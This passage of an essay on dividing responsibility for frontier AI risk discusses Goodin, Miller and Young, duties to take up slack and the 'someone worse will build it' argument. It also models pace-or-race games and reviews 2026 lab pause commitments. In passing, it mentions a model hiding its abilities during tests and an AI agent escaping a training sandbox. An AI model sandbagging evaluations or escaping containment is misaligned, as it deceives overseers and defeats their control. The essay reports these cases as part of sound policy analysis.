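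Unlike capacity, vulnerability in this sense is a relation between two parties. If ten people could close the village well, the villagers would depend less on any one of them, though each would be just as able to close it. Because only the keeper can close it, the keeper's duty is especially strong. A hospital that runs on a single lab's model depends on that lab in a similar way, and so does the public on the few people who decide whether to release a dangerous model.

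Goodin's principle needs limits, however. A café owner is vulnerable to whoever opens a better café next door, but the newcomer has no duty to protect the owner's profits. The principle is more convincing for interests such as life and health, which the worst AI risks threaten.

### Miller's connection theory

In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller discusses remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right. His connection theory combines several grounds for assigning it. In a passage that Thom Brooks quotes, Miller calls it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when it can be relieved, and concludes that we must hold somebody responsible for relieving it.

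In Gunnemyr's account of the theory, an actor may be responsible because it caused the harm, was morally at fault, benefits from the harm, can relieve it, or shares a community with the people who suffer. A dye company that followed the best advice of the day caused the danger but was not at fault, whereas one that ignored warnings about rust both caused the danger and was at fault. Community includes ties within families, groups of colleagues and nations, so a government would have a stronger duty to protect its own citizens from a dangerous model than to protect foreigners.

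Miller does not rank the connections in advance, so when several actors are connected to the same problem, we have to judge how strong each connection is. One advantage is that if the dye company is bankrupt, the duty to help the village can pass to the landowner or the farmer. The theory was designed for suffering that already exists, but exposure to a serious risk is arguably a bad situation too.

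Brooks objects in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities* (2002) that, under the theory, a state that is morally responsible for causing deprivation abroad may not have to remedy it, because another state may be better placed to help. Brooks adds that no international mechanism ensures that the responsible states assist anyone. Billing the dye company afterwards answers the first objection in principle, but between states there is often nobody to enforce the bill.

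A theory that relies on weighing different grounds for responsibility also lets each actor choose the one that suits it. Labs can say that governments have the power to regulate, governments can say that labs are building the models, and investors can say that they do neither. All of these statements are true, so none of them justifies doing nothing.

### Young's social connection model

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political theorist Iris Marion Young describes a supply chain in which responsibility is even more scattered. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an American importer, who dealt with a Philippine exporter, who hired a contractor, who used many small factories, some of which passed work on to people sewing at home. Workers at the bottom of such chains often receive less than 6% of the retail price. Factory owners can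 say that competitors would undercut them if they paid more, and shoppers can say that they have never met the workers.

Young defines structural injustice as a wrong that arises when many people pursue ordinary goals within accepted rules. The liability model of responsibility, as Young calls it, assigns responsibility to identifiable wrongdoers and absolves everyone else. Under Young's own social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by joining with others.

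This does not give everyone the same amount to do. Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004), an account of a talk by Young, lists four parameters that people can use to decide where to put their effort:

- Power is the capacity to change the process. A leading lab has a great deal of it, as does a government that buys the lab's products.
- Privilege is an advantageous position within the structure, which often brings some capacity to change it. An early investor in a lab may be privileged without having any say in its decisions.
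- Interest is a stake in change. People whose safety or jobs are at risk have an interest even if they have little power.
- Collective ability is access to groups that can organise people. Members of a trade union or a scientific society may have it without being rich or powerful.

Young's third parameter gives victims a share of the responsibility for a practical reason, though this can look like blaming them. Garment workers know the most about their own conditions, and outside monitoring that ignores the workers is often ineffective or even harmful. They may need support from richer people far away before they can organise safely.

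Gunnemyr argues that taking part in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. Campaigners against the trade in rhino horn generally do not buy any, but they do not seem wrong to think they should oppose it. Teenagers held as slaves in Thai brothels take part in the system that exploits them, yet many have no real opportunity to challenge it. Gunnemyr also points out that all four of Young's parameters concern some form of capacity. It is odd for capacity to determine how much people should do but not whether they should do anything.

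Gunnemyr would base duties on the grounds in Miller's list instead of on participation. These duties are *pro tanto*, meaning that other duties can outweigh them. A country with no AI industry could then have a duty to help with inspections if it had the experts, while a poorly paid worker who labels training data might have almost no duty.

Young's model only partly fits frontier AI. Labs work under competitive pressure and follow norms that most of their industry accepts, but there are far fewer labs than garment factories, and one can often trace the decision to release a model to particular people. The liability model, which Young never wanted to abolish, works well in such cases.

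### Does Young let wrongdoers off?

Young died in 2006 before finishing *Responsibility for Justice*, the book that develops this model. It came out in 2011 with a foreword by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks Young lets people off too easily. Nussbaum argues that someone who has a duty to help change an unjust system and puts it off for years may deserve blame for the delay. Under a model that only looks forward, that person would have a new duty each year but never be blamed for the ones they missed.

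Young avoided assigning blame because people who feel accused tend to defend themselves or accuse someone else, and may then be less willing to cooperate. She allowed that those who fail to act "can and should be criticized", but, as Gunnemyr complains, left it unclear how criticism differs from blame.

Young could not answer Nussbaum, so others have had to work out a reply. Part of it is already in Young's text, where she says that factory managers who hire thugs to beat workers are guilty in the ordinary sense, but that their guilt does not absolve the companies that sell the clothes. Gunnemyr adds that Young could accept Nussbaum's point without changing much. A new chief executive has a duty to deal with financial trouble that began under a predecessor, and is to blame only if they neglect it. Similarly, people can acquire a duty without having done anything wrong and become blameworthy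 by ignoring it.

This seems right, but it creates a problem for Young's view that victims share responsibility. Young defended that view partly by saying that the model doesn't involve blaming anyone. If people are to blame for failing in the duty, Young needs to excuse those who never had a reasonable chance to act.

Blame probably also discourages cooperation less than Young feared. Barry and Ferracioli think campaigners against sweatshops succeeded partly because blaming large companies such as Nike made ordinary shoppers feel involved. A lab that has promised an evaluation team for three years without hiring one should hire it now, and the delay is a good reason to trust its next promise less.

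### A division with invented figures

The invented figures below illustrate one way to turn these grounds into shares. Each column except the last divides 100% of the burden among four kinds of actor on a single ground. The last column is the unweighted average.

| | Contribution | Benefit | Capacity | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 60 | 50 | 25 | 45 |
| Researchers | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
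| Funders | 15 | 35 | 23 | 24 |
| Governments | 20 | 10 | 50 | 27 |

For example, the labs' average is (60 + 50 + 25) ÷ 3 = 45. If only capacity counts, governments carry the largest share at 50%, and the labs carry 25%. If only contribution and benefit count, weighted equally, the labs carry 55% and governments carry 15%, which is less than funders carry.

Between these extremes, the order depends on how much weight capacity gets. If the other two grounds split the remaining weight equally, governments overtake funders once capacity gets more than about 27%, and overtake labs at about 62%. Researchers come last under any weighting of the columns, and labs come first unless capacity counts for well over half.

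Shares like these are useful for dividing a bill. If an independent testing fund cost $100 million a year, then under the equal-weight column labs would pay $45 million, researchers $4 million, funders $24 million and governments $27 million. Nobody has a formula for the right weights, but actors who disagree about them could still bargain over a number. They would also have to divide the governments' share between countries, a familiar problem from climate treaties, under which some states are expected to do more than others.

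### What percentages leave out

A lab cannot meet many of its most important duties by paying its share of the costs. A lab that pays its full $45 million must still not release a model that it knows to be dangerous. Each lab must also protect its own models from theft. It makes no sense for a lab to provide 45% of that protection and leave the rest to others, because a thief who fails at four labs can still succeed at the fifth.

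Someone with a small share of the burden can still have a large duty. If 4,000 researchers split their 4% equally, each would carry 0.001% of the burden. But one of them might discover that a model has been hiding its abilities during tests, and would then have a duty to report it that is far out of proportion to that share. Goodin's principle explains this duty better than an average does, because everyone else depends on the one person who knows.

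Only a state can compel developers to comply. Labs and funders could pay for every inspector, but they could not force an unwilling developer to let the inspectors in. If governments contribute their $27 million but pass no laws, money from the other actors cannot replace those laws. Funders can press the labs they finance, but only until those labs find other funders. A state's duty to use its legal powers therefore depends much more on its special position than on its average score.

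The columns also overlap. A lab trains a model with its researchers' work and its funders' money, so one training run appears in three rows, and someone has to decide how much of it belongs in each. Promises have no column because it is hard to say what percentage of a joint burden a particular promise represents. It is better to treat promises as separate duties and apply the shares to the remaining costs.

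### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the best available survey of expert opinion on who is responsible for AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey included 272 experts in 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one.

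For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose AI had median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. "Governance actors", a category that includes governments, regulators and standards bodies, had median scores of 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public and others whom AI affects indirectly mostly received scores of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. Suppliers of computing power and data received comparatively low scores.

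Experts gave different reasons for how they divided responsibility. One rated developers as primarily responsible because they decide a model's design and default settings. Another thought governance actors had extreme responsibility, "even more than private companies", because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. A third compared AI to a knife and argued that, at some point, the user of a general-purpose tool becomes more responsible than its maker.

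The scores are hard to interpret because experts gave a single score for three things. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (its skills and resources for doing so) and causal influence (how far it "causes or contributes to the harms"). A government might get a 5 because it has the power to act, and a lab might get a 5 because it creates the danger, but readers couldn't distinguish these reasons from the scores alone. Saeri and colleagues also describe causal influence elsewhere as belonging to whoever allows the harm by failing to act. A government that neglects to regulate might rate highly under that description and much lower under the survey's definition.

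The scores cannot replace the invented percentages either, because they do not add up to a fixed total. Several actors can all be "primarily responsible" for the same risk. The list of actors also had no separate categories for investors and donors or for individual researchers, and it grouped data suppliers with suppliers of computing power, although some experts thought the two have different responsibilities.

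The panel was also unrepresentative of those who would have to act. Of the 227 experts whose type of employer is known, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. The two groups that received the highest ratings therefore had little influence on those ratings. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried about it than other experts. Of the experts whose region is known, 79% were in Europe or North America.

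Even a perfectly representative panel of experts could not show what each actor owes. Experts know more than most people about which safeguards a lab can build and where a regulator lacks information, so their views are good evidence about who causes a risk and who can reduce it. But they have no comparable expertise in judging whether causing a risk matters more than profiting from it. Saeri and colleagues recognise that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data would not settle. A new survey could still ask separately who causes each risk, who can reduce it and who ought to act, to find out whether the experts gave labs and governments high scores for the same reasons.

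## When others do not do their part

Shares of a joint burden are easy to assign if everybody contributes. If five labs of equal size owed the invented testing fund $45 million a year, each would pay $9 million. If two of them refuse, the other three can keep paying $9 million each and leave the fund $18 million short, or they can pay $15 million each to cover the gap. An actor's fair share is what it would have to do if every other actor did its part. Slack-taking means doing more than that because others do less.

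It is easier to say what is owed when others don't do their part if the duty is to contribute money than if it is to slow down. A lab that slows down while its rivals carry on may lose its lead and achieve little, so its duty might shrink when they don't do their part. Some labs go further and argue that stopping would be wrong because someone worse would take over.

### Two rescuers and two children

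Two children are drowning in a pond, and two adults stand beside it. Each adult could wade in and carry out one child, and would only get their clothes wet. One adult walks away, and the other has time to save both children. Nearly everyone thinks the remaining adult must save both.

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy argues that helping people in need is a joint project, and that nobody has to sacrifice more for it than they would if everyone did their part. This seems to imply that the remaining adult may stop after saving one child, since each adult would have saved one if both had stayed. The principle is more attractive when applied to famine relief. Without some such limit, a person who gives generously would owe more each time a neighbour gave nothing, and the choices of selfish people would determine how much conscientious people must give up. Murphy accepts that the adult at the pond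 may stop, and suggests that our horror is at the character of someone who could watch the second child drown.

David Miller, whose connection theory assigns duties on several grounds, partly agrees. He thinks justice requires only a fair share, and that those who defaulted remain responsible for the shortfall. But when lives are at stake, a rescuer may have a humanitarian reason to do more, which others can encourage but not enforce. On this view, a government could make each of the three willing labs pay $9 million but could only ask each for the other $6 million.

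Anja Karnein, Zofia Stemplowska and Garrett Cullity all defend a duty to take up the slack. They argue, roughly, that the unfairness is between the two adults. The remaining rescuer has a good complaint against the adult who left but none against the second child, so the child should not be left to drown because of it. Someone has to bear the burden of the other adult's failure, and going into the water a second time is a far smaller burden than dying.

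This seems right about the pond, where the second rescue is easy and sure to work, but it does not make the duty unlimited. If a hundred children were drowning and ninety-nine rescuers had deserted, the last rescuer would be permitted to stop before collapsing. Taking up the slack can also encourage others to do less, since labs that expect a conscientious rival to cover the shortfall have less reason to pay. The three labs that pay $15 million should therefore keep a public record of what the other two owe and ask a government to collect it.

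### Pushing children into the pond

Murphy's limit applies to helping people whose trouble one did not cause. A lab that trains a dangerous model is more like someone pushing children into the pond than like a bystander. If five people are pushing children in and one of them stops, that person is not doing anyone else's share, and nobody is excused for continuing because the others do.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares Sam Altman, deciding whether to release GPT-5, to a taxi driver who wants to jump a bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at stake. Häggström thinks the labs need democratic consent and should have to show before release that the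 risk is small. He does not think each person should have a veto, because that would rule out almost any large project.

Some safety measures, however, go beyond ceasing to do harm. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. A lab may pace even when its own next model would be tolerably safe, to give the whole field more time. In that case, its rivals' behaviour matters. Suppose that a three-month delay costs a lab $1 billion if all its rivals delay too, and $5 billion if none does. Murphy's limit is on the sacrifice, so the lab would not have to delay alone for three months, but it would still have to sacrifice up to $1 billion in whatever way reduced the risk most. Defenders of slack-taking would ask for more if the extra sacrifice did some good. Under either view, rivals' inaction does not excuse a lab from acting.

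### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

A lab might grant all this and reply that a worse driver is waiting to take the wheel. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. If a careful lab stops, another company will replace it.
2. The replacement will be less careful.
3. The total risk will then be higher than if the careful lab had stayed.
4. A lab should do whatever makes the total risk lowest.

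It follows that the careful lab should stay.

A rough version of Premise 1 is plausible, because a departing lab's customers, engineers and chips would go somewhere. But replacement can be partial, and it takes time. If rivals took two years to absorb half of the lab's research effort, safety researchers would have gained something from the delay.

Premise 2 compares the lab with its most likely replacement, which may not be the worst possible company. If Anthropic closed, many of its customers would probably move to OpenAI or Google, so those are the companies to compare it with.

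Premise 3 does not follow from the first two, because replacement is only probable. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab stays, 12% if it leaves and a careless lab replaces it, and 7% if it leaves and nobody does. If *p* is the probability of replacement, the risk after leaving is

12*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + 5*p* per cent.

This is below 10% when *p* is less than 0.6, so the lab lowers the risk by leaving only if another lab is less than 60% likely to replace it. In general, the threshold is (*s* − *n*) ÷ (*r* − *n*), where *s* is the risk if the lab stays, *r* is the risk if another lab replaces it, and *n* is the risk if none does.

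Even when staying is better than leaving, the calculation doesn't determine how the lab should behave while it stays. The lab might lower the risk from 10% to 9% by holding back its most dangerous model. It should also want a law that keeps careless companies out of the market, because it could then leave and the risk would fall to 7%. A lab that uses the replacement argument while lobbying against licensing helps keep the market open to the careless companies it says would replace it.

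Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies less on replacement and more on influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a company that builds AI carefully can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist, because rivals copy its methods. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. If this effect is strong, the risk after the lab leaves is higher even when nobody replaces it. If *n* is 9% instead of 7%, leaving lowers the risk only when replacement is less than about 33% likely.

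### Integrity, bias and acceleration

Premise 4 is a moral claim, and the philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example against it. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a more zealous chemist. Williams thought that telling George to take the job simply because the result would be better misses something important. George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he is not responsible for the other chemist's, and his deepest commitments are part of who he is.

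A company has no lifelong convictions to betray, so the point about identity applies better to its staff, who have to decide whether to stay or resign. The point about responsibility applies to both. Without some limit on premise 4, an arms dealer could justify supplying a warlord on the grounds that a less scrupulous dealer would otherwise do it. But the stakes can be too large for integrity to settle the matter. In a world of eight billion people, the difference between a 10% and a 12% chance of human extinction is 160 million expected deaths. Häggström distrusts such calculations when the probability is minute, but a difference of two percentage points is too large for that objection to apply.

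A lab can also repeat the argument for every model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk someone would accept before wanting to halt AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 50% at the thirty-fifth.

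The people who estimate *p* usually have a stake in the answer. If the chance of replacement is 70%, the risk after leaving is 10.5% and the lab should stay, but if the chance is 50%, the risk is 9.5% and the lab should leave. Nobody can rule out an error of twenty points in that estimate, and a founder with billions of dollars in shares will find the higher figure easier to believe. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, distrust people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". They argue that industry leaders who think existing systems or their immediate successors might cause extinction should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. That may be too quick, since a lab could sincerely believe both that the danger is real and that another lab would replace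 it. But the lab should not be the only judge of either belief. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Such a promise is easier to trust if the company says in advance what evidence would change its mind and lets outsiders judge whether that evidence exists.

Finally, a careful lab may speed up the race by taking part. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, which is a bad bargain if the best practices are still far from good enough. Mowshowitz adds that a lab can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. If the 10% estimate left out this acceleration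 and the true risk from staying is 11%, leaving lowers the risk unless replacement is at least 80% likely. If the true risk is 12%, staying is never better. A replacement might speed up the race too, and if that also added one point, the threshold in the 11% case would fall to about 67%.

The replacement argument can therefore be sound, but only for a lab that would very likely be replaced if it left, is clearly safer than its likely replacement, and is not itself driving the race. It is a much stronger argument for staying in the field than for leading it.

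### Two labs that can pace or race

Many labs say they would slow down if others did. A simple model shows when they would have reason to keep their word. Two labs each choose to pace or race, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented numbers that stand for everything a lab cares about, including safety, money and market position. In each cell, Lab A's payoff comes first.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
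|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each lab does best if both pace (a payoff of 4) and worst if it paces alone (0), because it falls behind and the danger remains. A lab that races gets 3 if the other paces and 2 if both race. Suppose Lab A thinks Lab B will pace with probability *q*. Lab A can then expect 4*q* from pacing and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* from racing. Pacing is the better choice only if 4*q* is greater than 2 + *q*, so *q* must be above two thirds.

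Two labs that would both prefer to slow down may race because each is only 60% confident that the other will slow down. The problem gets worse with more labs. If five labs lead the field and one lab racing is enough to spoil the result, a lab needs to be more than two-thirds confident that all four rivals will slow down. If the rivals choose independently, it must be about 90% confident in each of them.

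Promises alone do not help much. A lab that plans to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival paces and only 2 if its rival races, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. Because honest and dishonest labs would both make this promise, the rival cannot learn much from it.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner can expect a lasting monopoly. Lab A then expects 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 3*q* from racing, and pacing is better only if *q* is greater than 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so racing is always better. Each lab races even if it is certain that the other will pace, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

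### When verification is enough

When the payoff from racing alone is 3, the labs lack only confidence that the other will slow, and verification can provide it. If inspectors can show Lab A that Lab B has slowed, *q* rises towards 1 and Lab A does better by slowing as well, without anyone having to threaten it.

When racing alone has a payoff of 5, inspectors who find that a rival is pacing only tell a lab that it has an opportunity to win. Something must make racing less attractive, such as a fine, a ban on sales or the loss of access to chips. Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of *f* on any lab that races. Pacing is then the better choice if *q* is greater than 2 − *f*. A penalty of 1 is just too small. With a penalty of 1.5, pacing is better for a lab that is more than 50% confident that its rival will pace, and with any penalty above 2, pacing is better whatever the rival does. If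 inspectors catch only half of the labs that race, the penalties have to be twice as large, so enforcement still depends on verification.

Labs might be able to enforce an agreement themselves if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each lab paces until it sees the other race, and then races for good. A lab that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, it does better by pacing when 4 ÷ (1 − *d*) is greater than 5 + 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which means *d* is above one third. Quick detection could then be enough to sustain the agreement even in the harder case.

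But this works only if there is a next round. A lab that expects AI to take over its research and give it an irreversible lead has no reason to fear later retaliation. As labs think they are getting closer to that point, they need an outside enforcer more, and there is less time to create one.

### Anthropic's revised pause commitment

Anthropic's scaling policy is a voluntary framework that sets out which safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more capable. Under earlier versions, Anthropic would stop training a model that crossed certain thresholds unless the right safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

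Contributors to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone. One pointed out that an early description of the policy promised to delay development "if needed" and did not add "unless other groups are not also delaying". Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, supports that reading. It says the old policy committed the company to making the risks from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did.

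Anthropic justifies the change with a version of the replacement argument. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will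 delay until its safeguards match or exceed theirs. It will also make a "significant effort" to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if this costs no more than it cost the competitor, but it will not necessarily delay to do so.

The commitments do not cover the hardest case, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it may still pause then and would strongly consider it, but has not promised to. It made its freedom to pause explicit in version 3.1, in April. In the model's terms, the policy is to pace when no rival is near or when all rivals are verifiably careful, and otherwise to decide at the time. That is a reasonable strategy for a lab that gets 0 from pacing alone. It also requires a lot of evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If every lab adopted the same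 policy and none could check how careful the others were, all of them might carry on even though they would prefer to stop.

The case has become less hypothetical. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

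The argument against pausing alone is also weaker when Anthropic extends it to other safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the revision turned some safeguards into industry-wide recommendations, including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting models from theft. Even if pausing alone is futile, a company that improves its security alone still makes its own dangerous model harder to steal. Anthropic can fairly say that the work would slow it down. The criticism is also somewhat softened because Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and now has to publish reports on the overall risk from its models.

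On November 30, Anthropic went further than the policy required. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In addition, Anthropic began to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on Reuters.

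Fourteen days is less than a quarter of even the shorter period, so Anthropic is waiting much less time alone than it thinks everyone should wait together. That is less than its fair share in days, but it might be more in competitive disadvantage, because a lab loses more ground by waiting alone than by waiting with its competitors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not punish it immediately, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-run cost of restraint.

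### OpenAI's pause and its call for shared limits

OpenAI also slowed down alone in September 2026, when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models. An AI agent had escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it paused "at a real competitive cost".

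The pause shows that a leading lab can stop without waiting for its rivals, but it is weaker evidence that a lab would slow down alone for long. Pausing after an escape protects the lab from a second accident, a benefit it would not get from a delay for the sake of the whole field. The pause is best seen as OpenAI meeting its duty not to run dangerous systems, which it would have had even if every rival had been reckless. Altman has accepted this principle in general terms, saying that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

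OpenAI wants other labs to join it in further restraint. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked rival labs to commit to shared limits on their models, defined partly by a score called perplexity. The labs would stay within each limit until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools to monitor it. They would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims.

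Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a model always gives the right continuation a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI published its models' scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. These figures are on the logarithmic scale, since perplexity cannot be lower than 1.

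In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. A lab that was only pretending to want limits would be less willing to give away such information, so the disclosure is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than a promise alone.

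Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. As Constantin points out, the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. In a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

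The proposal's lack of any way to check compliance or penalize violations matters, though it doesn't justify dismissing a first proposal. Unless someone checks compliance, the labs cannot be confident enough in one another to coordinate their pace, even when they would prefer to. And if a lab would gain most by racing while the others hold back, an agreement with no penalty would fail.

### Kaplan's reply on measurement

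Anthropic's chief science officer responded within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Both labs have now disclosed some private information in the hope of an agreement, which is more than an exchange of promises. Neither has yet committed to accepting a particular limit if the other does too.

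Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

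Labs could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need to read a lab's algorithms and training data to find subtler ones. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating if a lab changes its training objective for other reasons.

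While they wait, labs could also keep discovering better training methods without using them on large models. Larsen and colleagues call such a store of unused progress an overhang. A lab that broke the agreement could use it to catch up quickly to where it would have been without the agreement. In the two-lab model, this raises the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff rises from 3 to 5, an agreement that needed only inspectors would also need penalties. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress in pretraining algorithms too. They still think a limit on perplexity alone would be good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because labs could improve the standard later and the delay would give more time for safety work.

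A developer can find such a third party, but it is harder for that party to tell competitors what it has seen. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence might speed up other developers. That is a legitimate worry, because publishing a faster way to train models would intensify the race. But it means that rivals have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

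An agreement could get round this by asking evaluators to confirm a few agreed figures without publishing the methods behind them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Embedded evaluators could check these figures. The division of computing power may be the most useful for an agreement on pacing, since a lab that had promised to slow down but was still using as many chips to train its next model would have to explain why.

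## The duty to build institutions and the limits of interim authority

An agreement to slow down needs a body to appoint inspectors and decide when a lab has broken the agreement. Until that body exists, labs can work on their own safeguards, help create it, or do both.

A lab that improves its security makes its own models harder to steal. If it also helps to pass a law that requires good security, and a regulator enforces that law, everyone's models become harder to steal. Improving its own security is a first-order duty, a duty to reduce the risk directly by one's own conduct. Helping to pass the law is a second-order duty, a duty to get others to meet their first-order duties. The political philosopher Simon Caney uses these terms for climate change, where a government can cut its own emissions and also make millions of other people cut theirs.

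Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, lists six responses when others fail to do their part. An actor can settle for a less ambitious target, do more itself, accept harmful side effects on third parties, let victims impose burdens on the defaulters, give up other moral ideals, or change the incentives so that fewer people default in future. Taking up the slack is the second response, and building institutions belongs to the sixth. Caney thinks the right choice depends on an actor's power, opportunities and existing burdens. It also depends on timing, because some opportunities close. For example, the same argument for an AI law will probably achieve more while a Senate committee is drafting a bill than in the month after the bill fails.

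### Kant and Rawls on creating law

Immanuel Kant thought that people living without public law, in what philosophers call the state of nature, have a duty to leave it and enter a "civil condition", a society under common law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that, for Kant, people must do this to realise and preserve their innate right to freedom.

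One version of the argument concerns two honest farmers who disagree about their property boundary. Without a court, each can only enforce their own opinion, so the stronger farmer gets the field. Kant calls rights in this condition provisional, and most scholars trace the need for a state to these provisional rights, according to *Kant's Hylomorphic Formulation of Right and the Necessity of the State* (2022). A farmer who is right about the boundary still has no authority over the other. Likewise, a lab might have the world's best safety researchers and be right that a rival's model is dangerous, but it would still be a party to the dispute. This is a reason to create a judge and for the lab not to take that role itself.

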